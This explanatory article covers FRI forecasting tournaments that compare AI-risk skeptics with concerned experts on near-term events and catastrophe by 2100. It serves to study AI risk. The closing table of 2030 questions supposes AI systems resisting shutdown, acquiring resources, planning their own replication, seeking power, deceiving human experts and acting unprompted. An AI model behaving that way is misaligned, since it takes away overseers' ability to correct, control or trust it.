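# Short-run forecasts of AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts in forecasting tournaments

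## Who was asked, and what makes a near-term question informative

Between 2022 and 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, questioned people who disagree widely about the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). It asked them how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and also about much nearer events, most due by 2030, such as how well AI systems would do on particular tests. FRI hoped the questions about nearer events would help explain the disagreement about 2100 and perhaps narrow it as the outcomes became known.

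Most of the evidence comes from two studies. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller follow-up on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents carry out a study together and agree beforehand what evidence would change each side's views.

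### The institute and the people it asked

FRI grew out of the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, on the accuracy of political forecasts. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, the interviewer summarized a famous early result as showing that an attentive newspaper reader can at least compete with the experts. Tetlock cautioned in the same conversation that the finding does not justify ignoring people who know a subject well.

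In the fall of 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US intelligence services, opened a forecasting tournament. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* recounts that the agency posed short-term questions about foreign affairs, such as whether certain countries would leave the euro or whether Vladimir Putin and Dmitri Medvedev would switch jobs. Five teams entered, and a consulting firm ran a control group as a benchmark. The team that Tetlock and the decision scientist Barbara Mellers helped form beat the other four and the control group.

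The superforecasters came out of this line of work. They are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, Karger said they had given very accurate answers over a year or two to questions about foreign elections, the price of gold or the chance of protests in some country. Research suggests that their accuracy on such questions lasts.

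That record comes mostly from short-run questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average question stayed open for 214 days in the project that compared superforecasters with other participants, and that most of the evidence on forecasting by human judgment concerns geopolitics up to two years ahead. A later study by Tetlock and others found that experts did better than simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, though much worse than they did over two years. Nobody has measured accuracy over most of a century. Less is also known about forecasting rare events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is outside the tested range in both time and probability, since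 it is far off and many forecasters think it very unlikely.

The other group in the XPT were domain experts, participants whom FRI chose for their knowledge of AI or another source of catastrophic risk. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, counts 89 of them and 80 superforecasters in the tournament. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. "The experts" therefore sometimes means all 89 and sometimes only those who know AI, and the two groups' forecasts can differ.

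They were also volunteers, not a random sample of their fields. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. That is a guess, but a gap between the two groups in this tournament may still differ from the gap between generalists and the AI field at large.

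### How a question resolves

A forecasting question resolves when someone determines the answer, either yes or no or a particular value, under rules written in advance. These rules matter because two people using different definitions of "AI risk" may appear to agree or disagree when they don't. Karger said FRI's researchers found definitions in earlier writing that ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. The team spent about six months on definitions and gave participants about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

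In one tournament question, FRI asked when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers. The rules require the system to do most of the writing, with minimal human input, because otherwise a novelist who used a chatbot to correct punctuation might count. It must also be publicly known that the AI wrote the books, or a panel must decide that it did, because otherwise a book secretly written by an AI could leave the question unresolved.

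Careful wording reduces disagreement about what a question means but doesn't eliminate it. For the 2023 study, FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger conceded that two people could both expect this and still picture quite different degrees of progress.

### Why ask about 2030 to learn about 2100

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI well before anyone can score the long-run forecasts. A forecaster who gave a probability for 2100 in 2022 has to wait 78 years for the result, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be able to score the forecast. The 2023 study also counted a collapse of population or economy that lasts a million years as an existential catastrophe, which would take even longer to confirm.

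A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Questions about the next few years resolve quickly and cleanly, but it is debatable whether they bear on the fate of humanity. Questions about the fate of humanity are plainly relevant but may take decades to resolve. They proposed using both, and looking for early warning signs that people can check soon and that have some real link to the distant outcome. They also proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict what other skilled forecasters will say. These predictions can be scored within days, but only against opinions, and a whole group can share a mistake.

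A near-term question can help by testing the forecaster. If the people who do well on questions for 2024 and 2030 also do well on later ones, that is a reason to trust their longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure this link, with 2050 as the furthest date. A near-term question can also test a view of the world. If an AI catastrophe would probably have visible early signs by 2030, then whether they appear is evidence about the catastrophe itself, regardless of who forecast what.

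### What makes an answer informative

The standard measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability under one view of what happened, divided by its probability under the other view.

As an invented example, suppose one view gives a 60% chance that an AI system will run a profitable company for a full year without human help by the end of 2030, and a rival view gives 50%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2 to 1 in favor of the first view. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible would now put only about 55% on the first. If the rival view had instead given 5%, the same event would favor the first view by 12 to 1, and the same person would go from 50% to about 92%. In both cases, the odds between the two views after the event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

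If the event does not happen, the calculation uses the probability of that outcome under each view. With forecasts of 60% and 5%, those probabilities are 40% and 95%, so a "no" favors the second view by about 2.4 to 1. This is much weaker evidence than a "yes" would provide for the first view.

Many weak questions can partly make up for the lack of a strong one. Ten events that each favor the same view by 1.2 to 1 would together favor it by about 6 to 1 if they were independent. Questions about AI progress are seldom independent, because one fast year of research can raise a dozen test scores at once. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore wanted warning signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with each other.

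Their example of an uninformative question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. In their hypothetical numbers, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 15% whether the Red Sox win or lose. Their example of an informative question is whether AI will become strong at software engineering by 2030. The hypothetical chance of explosive growth is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, so learning the answer would change the forecast.

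A question with a high likelihood ratio is informative only if the event also has some real chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, they note, would dramatically raise the danger of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is thousands of times likelier but would barely raise the danger. Useful questions fall between these extremes. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise set aside "red flags", events that would change minds a great deal but will very probably never occur. They looked for questions whose answers would matter most on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability, and built formal measures on this idea.

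### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Any claim that "the two sides" agree or disagree depends on how someone drew the sides, and FRI's studies contain three different divisions.

The XPT's main comparison was between superforecasters and domain experts. It grouped people by background, not by their opinion of AI, so the superforecasters may include many people who worry about AI, and the experts many who don't.

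FRI also compared the same tournament's most and least AI-concerned participants, regardless of their credentials. A superforecaster who gave AI extinction an 8% chance would be grouped with the other superforecasters in the main comparison, but very likely with the most concerned participants in this one. Grouping by concern tests more directly whether forecasters with different views of 2100 also have different views of the next few years.

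For the 2023 study, FRI recruited two camps of eleven people each. The skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned camp, FRI wanted people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, it recruited AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several of them also had good public forecasting records, so the two camps were not simply forecasters and AI experts. Because FRI recruited people with opposing views, the distance between the camps doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

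The camps' names can also mislead. Some skeptics objected that they were worried about AI too. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Two findings, and why neither implies the other

When FRI compared the participants most and least concerned about AI in the 2022 tournament, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

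In the 2023 collaboration, FRI asked participants how they would revise their forecasts for 2100 if a given event did or did not happen by 2030. Even the answers to the best questions anyone came up with were expected to close little of the gap between the camps.

Similar forecasts of a near-term event do not imply that its outcome will have little effect on estimates of long-term risk. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Anna puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and would raise that to 35% if the event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Ben puts the risk at 1% and wouldn't change it in either case. They agree about the event, but its outcome will change Anna's estimate by 15 percentage points.

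Now suppose Anna gives the event a 60% chance and Ben gives it 5%, and both think it has nothing to do with catastrophe. By 2030 one of them will look like a much better forecaster of that event. If it happens, Anna will have given it 12 times the probability Ben did. But she will still put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and he will still put it at 1%, so people can disagree widely about a near-term event even if its outcome would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe.

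An onlooker might reasonably go further than Anna and Ben and give more weight to the long-run forecast of whoever was right about 2030. This is the first use of a near-term question, as a test of the forecaster, and it works only if accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over many decades.

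## The 2022 tournament: agreement on nearer events, disagreement about 2100

The XPT had 169 participants. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but a later FRI post by Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's count is probably right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

### Stages and rewards

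FRI required everyone to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, and a few people answered every question.

The tournament had four stages, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from all the fields. Next, it combined these into mixed teams and asked for revised forecasts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

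For questions that resolve by 2030, FRI paid forecasters according to a standard scoring rule, which rewards giving a high probability to what then happens. Nobody could check the later questions in time to pay anyone, so FRI scored those forecasts by how close they came to the median forecast of other participants. The median excluded people the forecaster had talked to, so a team could not raise its score just by agreeing on a number. Participants could also earn bonuses for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

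In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey (2023), one of the superforecasters, worried that scoring people against the median encouraged groupthink and might have discouraged them from using evidence that is hard to put into words. But the rewards were small, and McCluskey thought many people may simply have tried to be right.

The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is a reason to worry less if skill at predicting others' views indicates accuracy many decades ahead, but whether it does is still unknown.

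### The gap over 2100

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by then. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. The experts' forecasts were about eight times as high for extinction and nearly six times as high for catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points was much wider for catastrophe.

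Karger thinks the choice between ratios and percentage points depends on how the forecasts will be used. An analyst who multiplies the probability of extinction by the damage it would cause will get an answer eight times as large with the experts' figure as with the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% will care that the experts' forecast is above that limit and the superforecasters' is below it.

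Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't simply overstate all small probabilities. Asteroid strikes, unlike AI catastrophes, have a long record from which to estimate a rate. But the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the results that people who gave higher forecasts for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may come from a broader disagreement about how fragile the world is.

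The exact figures may also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

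Nearly three months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. McCluskey saw some convergence on AI risk between the AI experts and the superforecasters. Since the superforecasters had lowered their estimates too, the experts must have lowered theirs by more. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by correcting misreadings of the questions, but agreed that the overall change was small.

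### The most and least concerned on nearer questions

FRI sorted participants by their forecasts of AI risk and compared the top third with the bottom third to see whether different expectations of the next few years explained the gap. The median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% in the most concerned third and 0.01% in the least concerned third, a 750-fold difference that is far larger than the one between experts and superforecasters.

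FRI then compared the median forecasts of the most and least concerned thirds on the shorter-run questions. If fear of AI in 2100 came from expecting unusually fast progress in the 2020s, the most concerned third should have forecast larger training runs and earlier breakthroughs. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that few short-run questions had very different medians.

Spending on the largest AI experiment was one of the few nearer-term questions on which the two groups differed. For 2030, the median forecast was $156 million among the most concerned third and $100 million among the least concerned third. Of the disputed questions that would probably resolve within the decade, McCluskey considered this the most promising, but did not expect the answer to change anyone's view of catastrophe much. The gap between the groups was small compared with their distance from McCluskey's own 2030 forecast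 of $12 billion, about 77 times the most concerned group's median.

They may not have started out so close. During the tournament, the AI experts' median on this question fell from $10 billion to $180 million. So at least on spending, some of the final agreement came from the discussion rather than from what people already believed. FRI had too few early forecasts to measure such changes across the shorter-run questions as a whole, which Karger called a flaw of the project.

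The 45 questions also covered many topics other than AI. Some were about inputs to AI research, such as the price of computing power, for which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives target dates of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was about the future of democracy. The questions that have since resolved include some on bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* People who disagree about AI have no obvious reason to disagree about carbon capture. Only their agreement on the AI questions is much evidence about the source of their dispute, so the finding is narrower than the total of 45 questions makes it look.

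Karger expected the more accurate forecasters on these questions to be neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest. The shorter-run questions track particular quantities, such as the cost of a training run, but the risk in 2100 depends on how AI spreads through the economy over decades and how governments respond. Karger pointed out that economists still argue about why some countries grew rich in the past, even though they already have the data. Karger called it "wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would show who was right about AI.

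### Superforecasters and AI experts compared

The table compares the superforecasters with the AI experts, not the most concerned third with the least concerned third, so differences between its groups do not contradict the finding about those thirds. All figures are medians from Hadshar and from Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
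| Spending on the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | about $65 million |
| Year by which an AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
| Year in which "advanced AI" arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Chance that the world economy grows more than 15% in a single year by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |

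Karger called the agreement about AI progress remarkable and said the sharpest disagreement, apart from the risk questions, was about economic growth. Two people who expect equally capable AI can still disagree about growth if one thinks businesses will adopt it quickly and the other expects regulation and slow adoption to spread the gains over decades.

The evidence for a gap on growth is weaker than it appears. FRI surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. Only five of the AI experts who responded had forecast growth during the tournament, and their median was 25%. When FRI asked 23 AI experts the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. FRI also asked about "transformative AI", defined as growth above 15% in a year, and the same 23 experts gave it a 15% chance by 2070. That is inconsistent with their 5% by 2100, since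 any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. The superforecasters' answers were inconsistent too, but by less, at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

### When they expected AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. People disagree about what qualifies as AGI, and the tournament approached the question in two ways.

The question on "advanced AI" required a single system to have four abilities. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must also answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval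 from 2029 to 2100.

The other question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. If Bostrom says nothing clear, a panel of experts will guess what he would say. The two groups differed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The AI experts' probability for 2030 was nine times the superforecasters', while both groups thought AGI likely by 2100. An affirmation by 2030 would favor the AI experts' forecast by 9 to 1. No affirmation by then would favor the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely. The AI experts' numbers on this question come from only five people.

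Both groups expected AGI later than some other forecasters did. When the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker definition of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. The tournament's definition of advanced AI was between these two in strength, but even the AI experts' median was later than both Metaculus dates.

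Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another on both questions. Hadshar found that the standard deviation of their forecasts fell by 38% for the date of advanced AI and by 42% for the Bostrom question. Among the AI experts, it rose by 35% and 207%, respectively. But with nine experts on one question and five on the other, a single person could have caused much of the rise.

Forecasts of when AGI would arrive also depended heavily on the question's wording. In the later survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% that this would happen by 2070, although in the tournament they had given about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% thought it had at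 least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast rose from 0.225% to 1%. That was still only a third of the AI experts' forecast, which did not assume AGI by any date.

### How much the groups agreed

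Superforecasters expected an AI system to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both groups therefore thought AI would match the best young mathematicians within about 13 years. Karger similarly took the medians on the bestseller question, 2038 and 2050, to mean that both groups expected AI to do impressive things that it could not do in 2022.

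Five years is a large difference when judging who forecasts better. A forecaster whose median is 2030 gives an even chance to a gold medal by then, and one whose median is 2035 will usually give less. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either median but closer to the experts'. It is fair to say that both groups agreed on the general direction, but this can obscure differences in expected speed that will matter when the questions resolve.

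On other questions, the groups' forecasts were close mainly because everyone was unsure. The two groups' intervals for when advanced AI will arrive overlap from 2035 to 2100, and the 14 years between their medians are few compared with that 65-year overlap. If advanced AI arrived during the overlap, the date would hardly ever show that one group was right and the other wrong.

Groups with similar medians can also disagree about extreme outcomes. Suppose two groups both give a median of $100 million for the largest training run in 2030, but one gives a 10% chance that it will cost more than $10 billion and the other gives 0.1%. If spending passed $10 billion, the result would favor the first group's forecast by 100 to 1. This matters for AI risk because many people who fear a catastrophe are worried about unusually fast progress, which they may not consider the most likely course.

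Small samples also make it easy to miss a real difference between the most and least concerned forecasters. On one optional question, about the most computing power used in an AI experiment, FRI received forecasts from 33 superforecasters, two AI experts and five other experts. If the most and least concerned thirds were equally represented among those 40 people, each group's median came from about 13 forecasters.

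The tournament's evidence therefore supports only the claim that participants' level of concern about AI in 2100 was a poor guide to their middle estimates for nearer events. Concerned and unconcerned participants may still have pictured the next decade differently.

### Early criticism

FRI published the results in July 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. That year, Scott Alexander pointed out in "The Extinction Tournament", an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024 already looked too low, since estimates for GPT-4 were around $60 million. A reader replied that low forecasts tend to be proved wrong before high ones. A single expensive run can disprove a low forecast, but a forecast of very high spending can't be disproved until the deadline. The group that expected less progress will therefore often look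 worse at first, even if the other group turns out to be just as wrong.

Other critics thought the participants knew too little about AI. McCluskey, who had contact with only a small fraction of them, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. On the question about extinction from AI, superforecasters outnumbered AI experts 88 to 27, and McCluskey suspected that this put mild peer pressure on the experts. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely at the case against that view. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Both critics could be right, in which case more expertise might have moved the forecasts in either direction.

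The discussion also drew complaints. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey thought they yielded very little after the first couple of weeks. FRI assigned each person at least 15 questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

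Laird, another participant, doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in comment threads, where replies come hours or days later. Laird had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. One forecaster, whose dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames, typically waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. Others remembered careless answers, including one that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

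People sometimes changed their minds when someone raised a point they had missed. McCluskey began with a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, then raised it to 2% after another participant mentioned alien invasion and the organizers confirmed that it would count. When someone doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect, McCluskey pointed to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and persuaded them that the problem might be solvable. These exchanges suggest that better discussion could have moved some forecasts, though not necessarily toward agreement.

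The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024. After the journal version of the tournament paper appeared, the Unjournal used the language model Claude 4.5 to check how closely the revisions followed its evaluators' suggestions. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, it said that some changes seemed to reflect their advice, but that the paper still lacked several larger changes they had suggested, including more statistical measures and inference. It acknowledged that this assessment might be wrong. More statistics would be especially useful for the finding about nearer events, since they could show how large a difference between the most and least concerned participants FRI might have missed.

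FRI designed its 2023 study to test the complaint that discussion in the 2022 tournament was too shallow. If that had kept forecasters from agreeing, deeper discussion in a much smaller group should have brought their forecasts closer together. The study also tested whether different expectations about the next few years explained the disagreement about 2100.

The new design only partly addressed the complaint about expertise. Rosenberg and colleagues classified all the concerned participants as domain experts, but most of the skeptics were still superforecasters.

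## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: what each camp expected by 2030

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for months on an online platform, but nobody required two people who disagreed to work out why. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had not required video calls or stepped in when a pair failed to converge. The 2023 study required the calls and stepped in when pairs failed to converge. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024.

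### Eight weeks of reading, calls and forecasts

FRI asked the eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and the eleven concerned participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week, and paid them hourly for up to 10. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for in eight weeks, while the median concerned participant worked 31.

FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world, along with other material on existential risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants were given no equivalent preparation on the skeptics' arguments. The study was therefore a better test of the complaint that superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments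 for concern than of the complaint that concerned experts talk mostly to each other.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and intervened a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other camp. They summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are shorter-term questions whose answers might change their forecasts for 2100. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

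Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI then asked participants to forecast four questions more carefully, spending about an hour on each. Three covered events from the ten-minute rounds, and the fourth was about economic growth by 2070.

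### Whether each camp understood the other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and found that each camp's own arguments mostly matched its opponents' account of them. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for worry is largely theoretical, and that people will probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants listed all four points when they summarized the skeptics' case. The skeptics knew that their opponents were impressed by the speed of recent progress, expected competition to make developers careless, and considered alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) hard and unsolved.

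Both accounts had gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) list of the concerned camp's answers includes none to the skeptics' doubt that AI systems would want to harm people, or to their view that 2100 is too soon. The skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, that survival would also require many things to go right. A reader who commented on FRI's announcement noticed this omission. It matters because the argument is the reverse of the skeptics' own point that many things would have to go wrong.

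FRI's researchers judged for themselves how well each camp's account of the other's arguments matched the real ones. In a stricter test, outsiders would have tried to tell a camp's real arguments from its opponents' imitations. FRI didn't ask participants whether they felt understood, though some said unprompted that the other side had misread their arguments or had its facts wrong. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

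Rosenberg and colleagues describe the study in one place as "moderate evidence" and in another as "strong evidence" that misunderstanding and lack of engagement do not explain the dispute. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because being able to list an opponent's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding, and the researchers acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer to reach.

### Who changed their forecast, and why

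The study's ultimate question (U) was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the two months, the skeptics' median forecast on U rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9.

In a camp of eleven people, the median is the middle person's forecast. The same participant was in the middle of the concerned camp at the start, with a forecast of 25%, and at the end, with 20%. This participant attributed the change to a development outside the project, saying that relevant people had taken the risk even more seriously than expected. If this participant had not changed their forecast, the camp's median would have stayed at 25%.

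Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including the median participant, cited how policymakers and the public reacted to AI risk in the months after GPT-4 came out. One of them went from 60% to 30%, the largest drop in the study, partly because public awareness had shifted. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some useful regulation.

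Only one of the six explicitly credited the project's discussions. This person lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humanity doesn't die out soon afterwards. Another had found the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species less bleak than they had thought, and the last gave no reason.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% out of concern about a period in which AI systems exert growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another started at 0.000001%, then estimated a chance of about 50% that the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upward. This skeptic concluded that the forecast was already too low,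 multiplied it by ten and later raised it again, admitting that there was little logic behind the second increase.

FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions, so it can't tell how much of the movement would have happened anyway. The 2022 tournament has the same problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during that tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That narrowed the gap in percentage points by more than half. The 2023 project narrowed it by a fifth despite its more intensive format, but FRI had also chosen people who disagreed more strongly.

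Small changes are common when opponents work together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and about 41% said it was complicated. Excluding the typing error, 15 of FRI's 22 participants changed their estimate, mostly by a small amount. The scholars could also learn from the results of joint studies, while FRI's participants had mainly each other's arguments, and the events they were forecasting were mostly years away.

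Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the result counted against the concerned camp. The reader wrote that an argument is probably not good enough if it can't persuade people with good forecasting records to put the risk at even 1% or 2%. That reasoning also counts against the skeptics' arguments, because several concerned participants had good forecasting records too, and eight of the eleven still put the risk above 10% after hearing the skeptics' case.

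### The forecasts for 2030

The camps disagreed about much of what would happen within seven years. The table gives each camp's median ten-minute forecast for each of the 33 events, sorted by the concerned camp's forecast minus the skeptics', in percentage points, from highest to lowest. "Convergent sub-goals" are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help an intelligent system achieve almost any other goal.

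| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing convergent sub-goals | 65% | 14% |
| The US carries out at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% |
| METR finds that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 40% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
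| The median XPT superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% |
| At least 40% of a panel from other sciences agree that most intelligent agents would pursue convergent sub-goals | 50% | 30% |
| Information technology and communications make up over 70% of the S&P 500 share index | 20% | 1% |
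| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 3% |
| AI alone produces five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
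| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |
| Half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a security breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% | 10% |
| The US and China belong to an intergovernmental body on AI safety standards | 25% | 15% |
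| A leading model proves capable of sustained deception of human experts | 15% | 5% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with a higher threshold for deaths or damage | 9% | 0.2% |
| AI, unprompted, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% |
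| Armed conflict breaks out between Taiwan and China | 30% | 25% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 10% | 5% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of at least six months in AI development | 5% | 3% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election without human direction | 2% | 0.3% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% |
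| At least 15% of Americans polled name AI as the most important problem | 5% | 5% |
| Supporters of one US party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| One of the top four AI laboratories is in a non-democracy | 10% | 20% |

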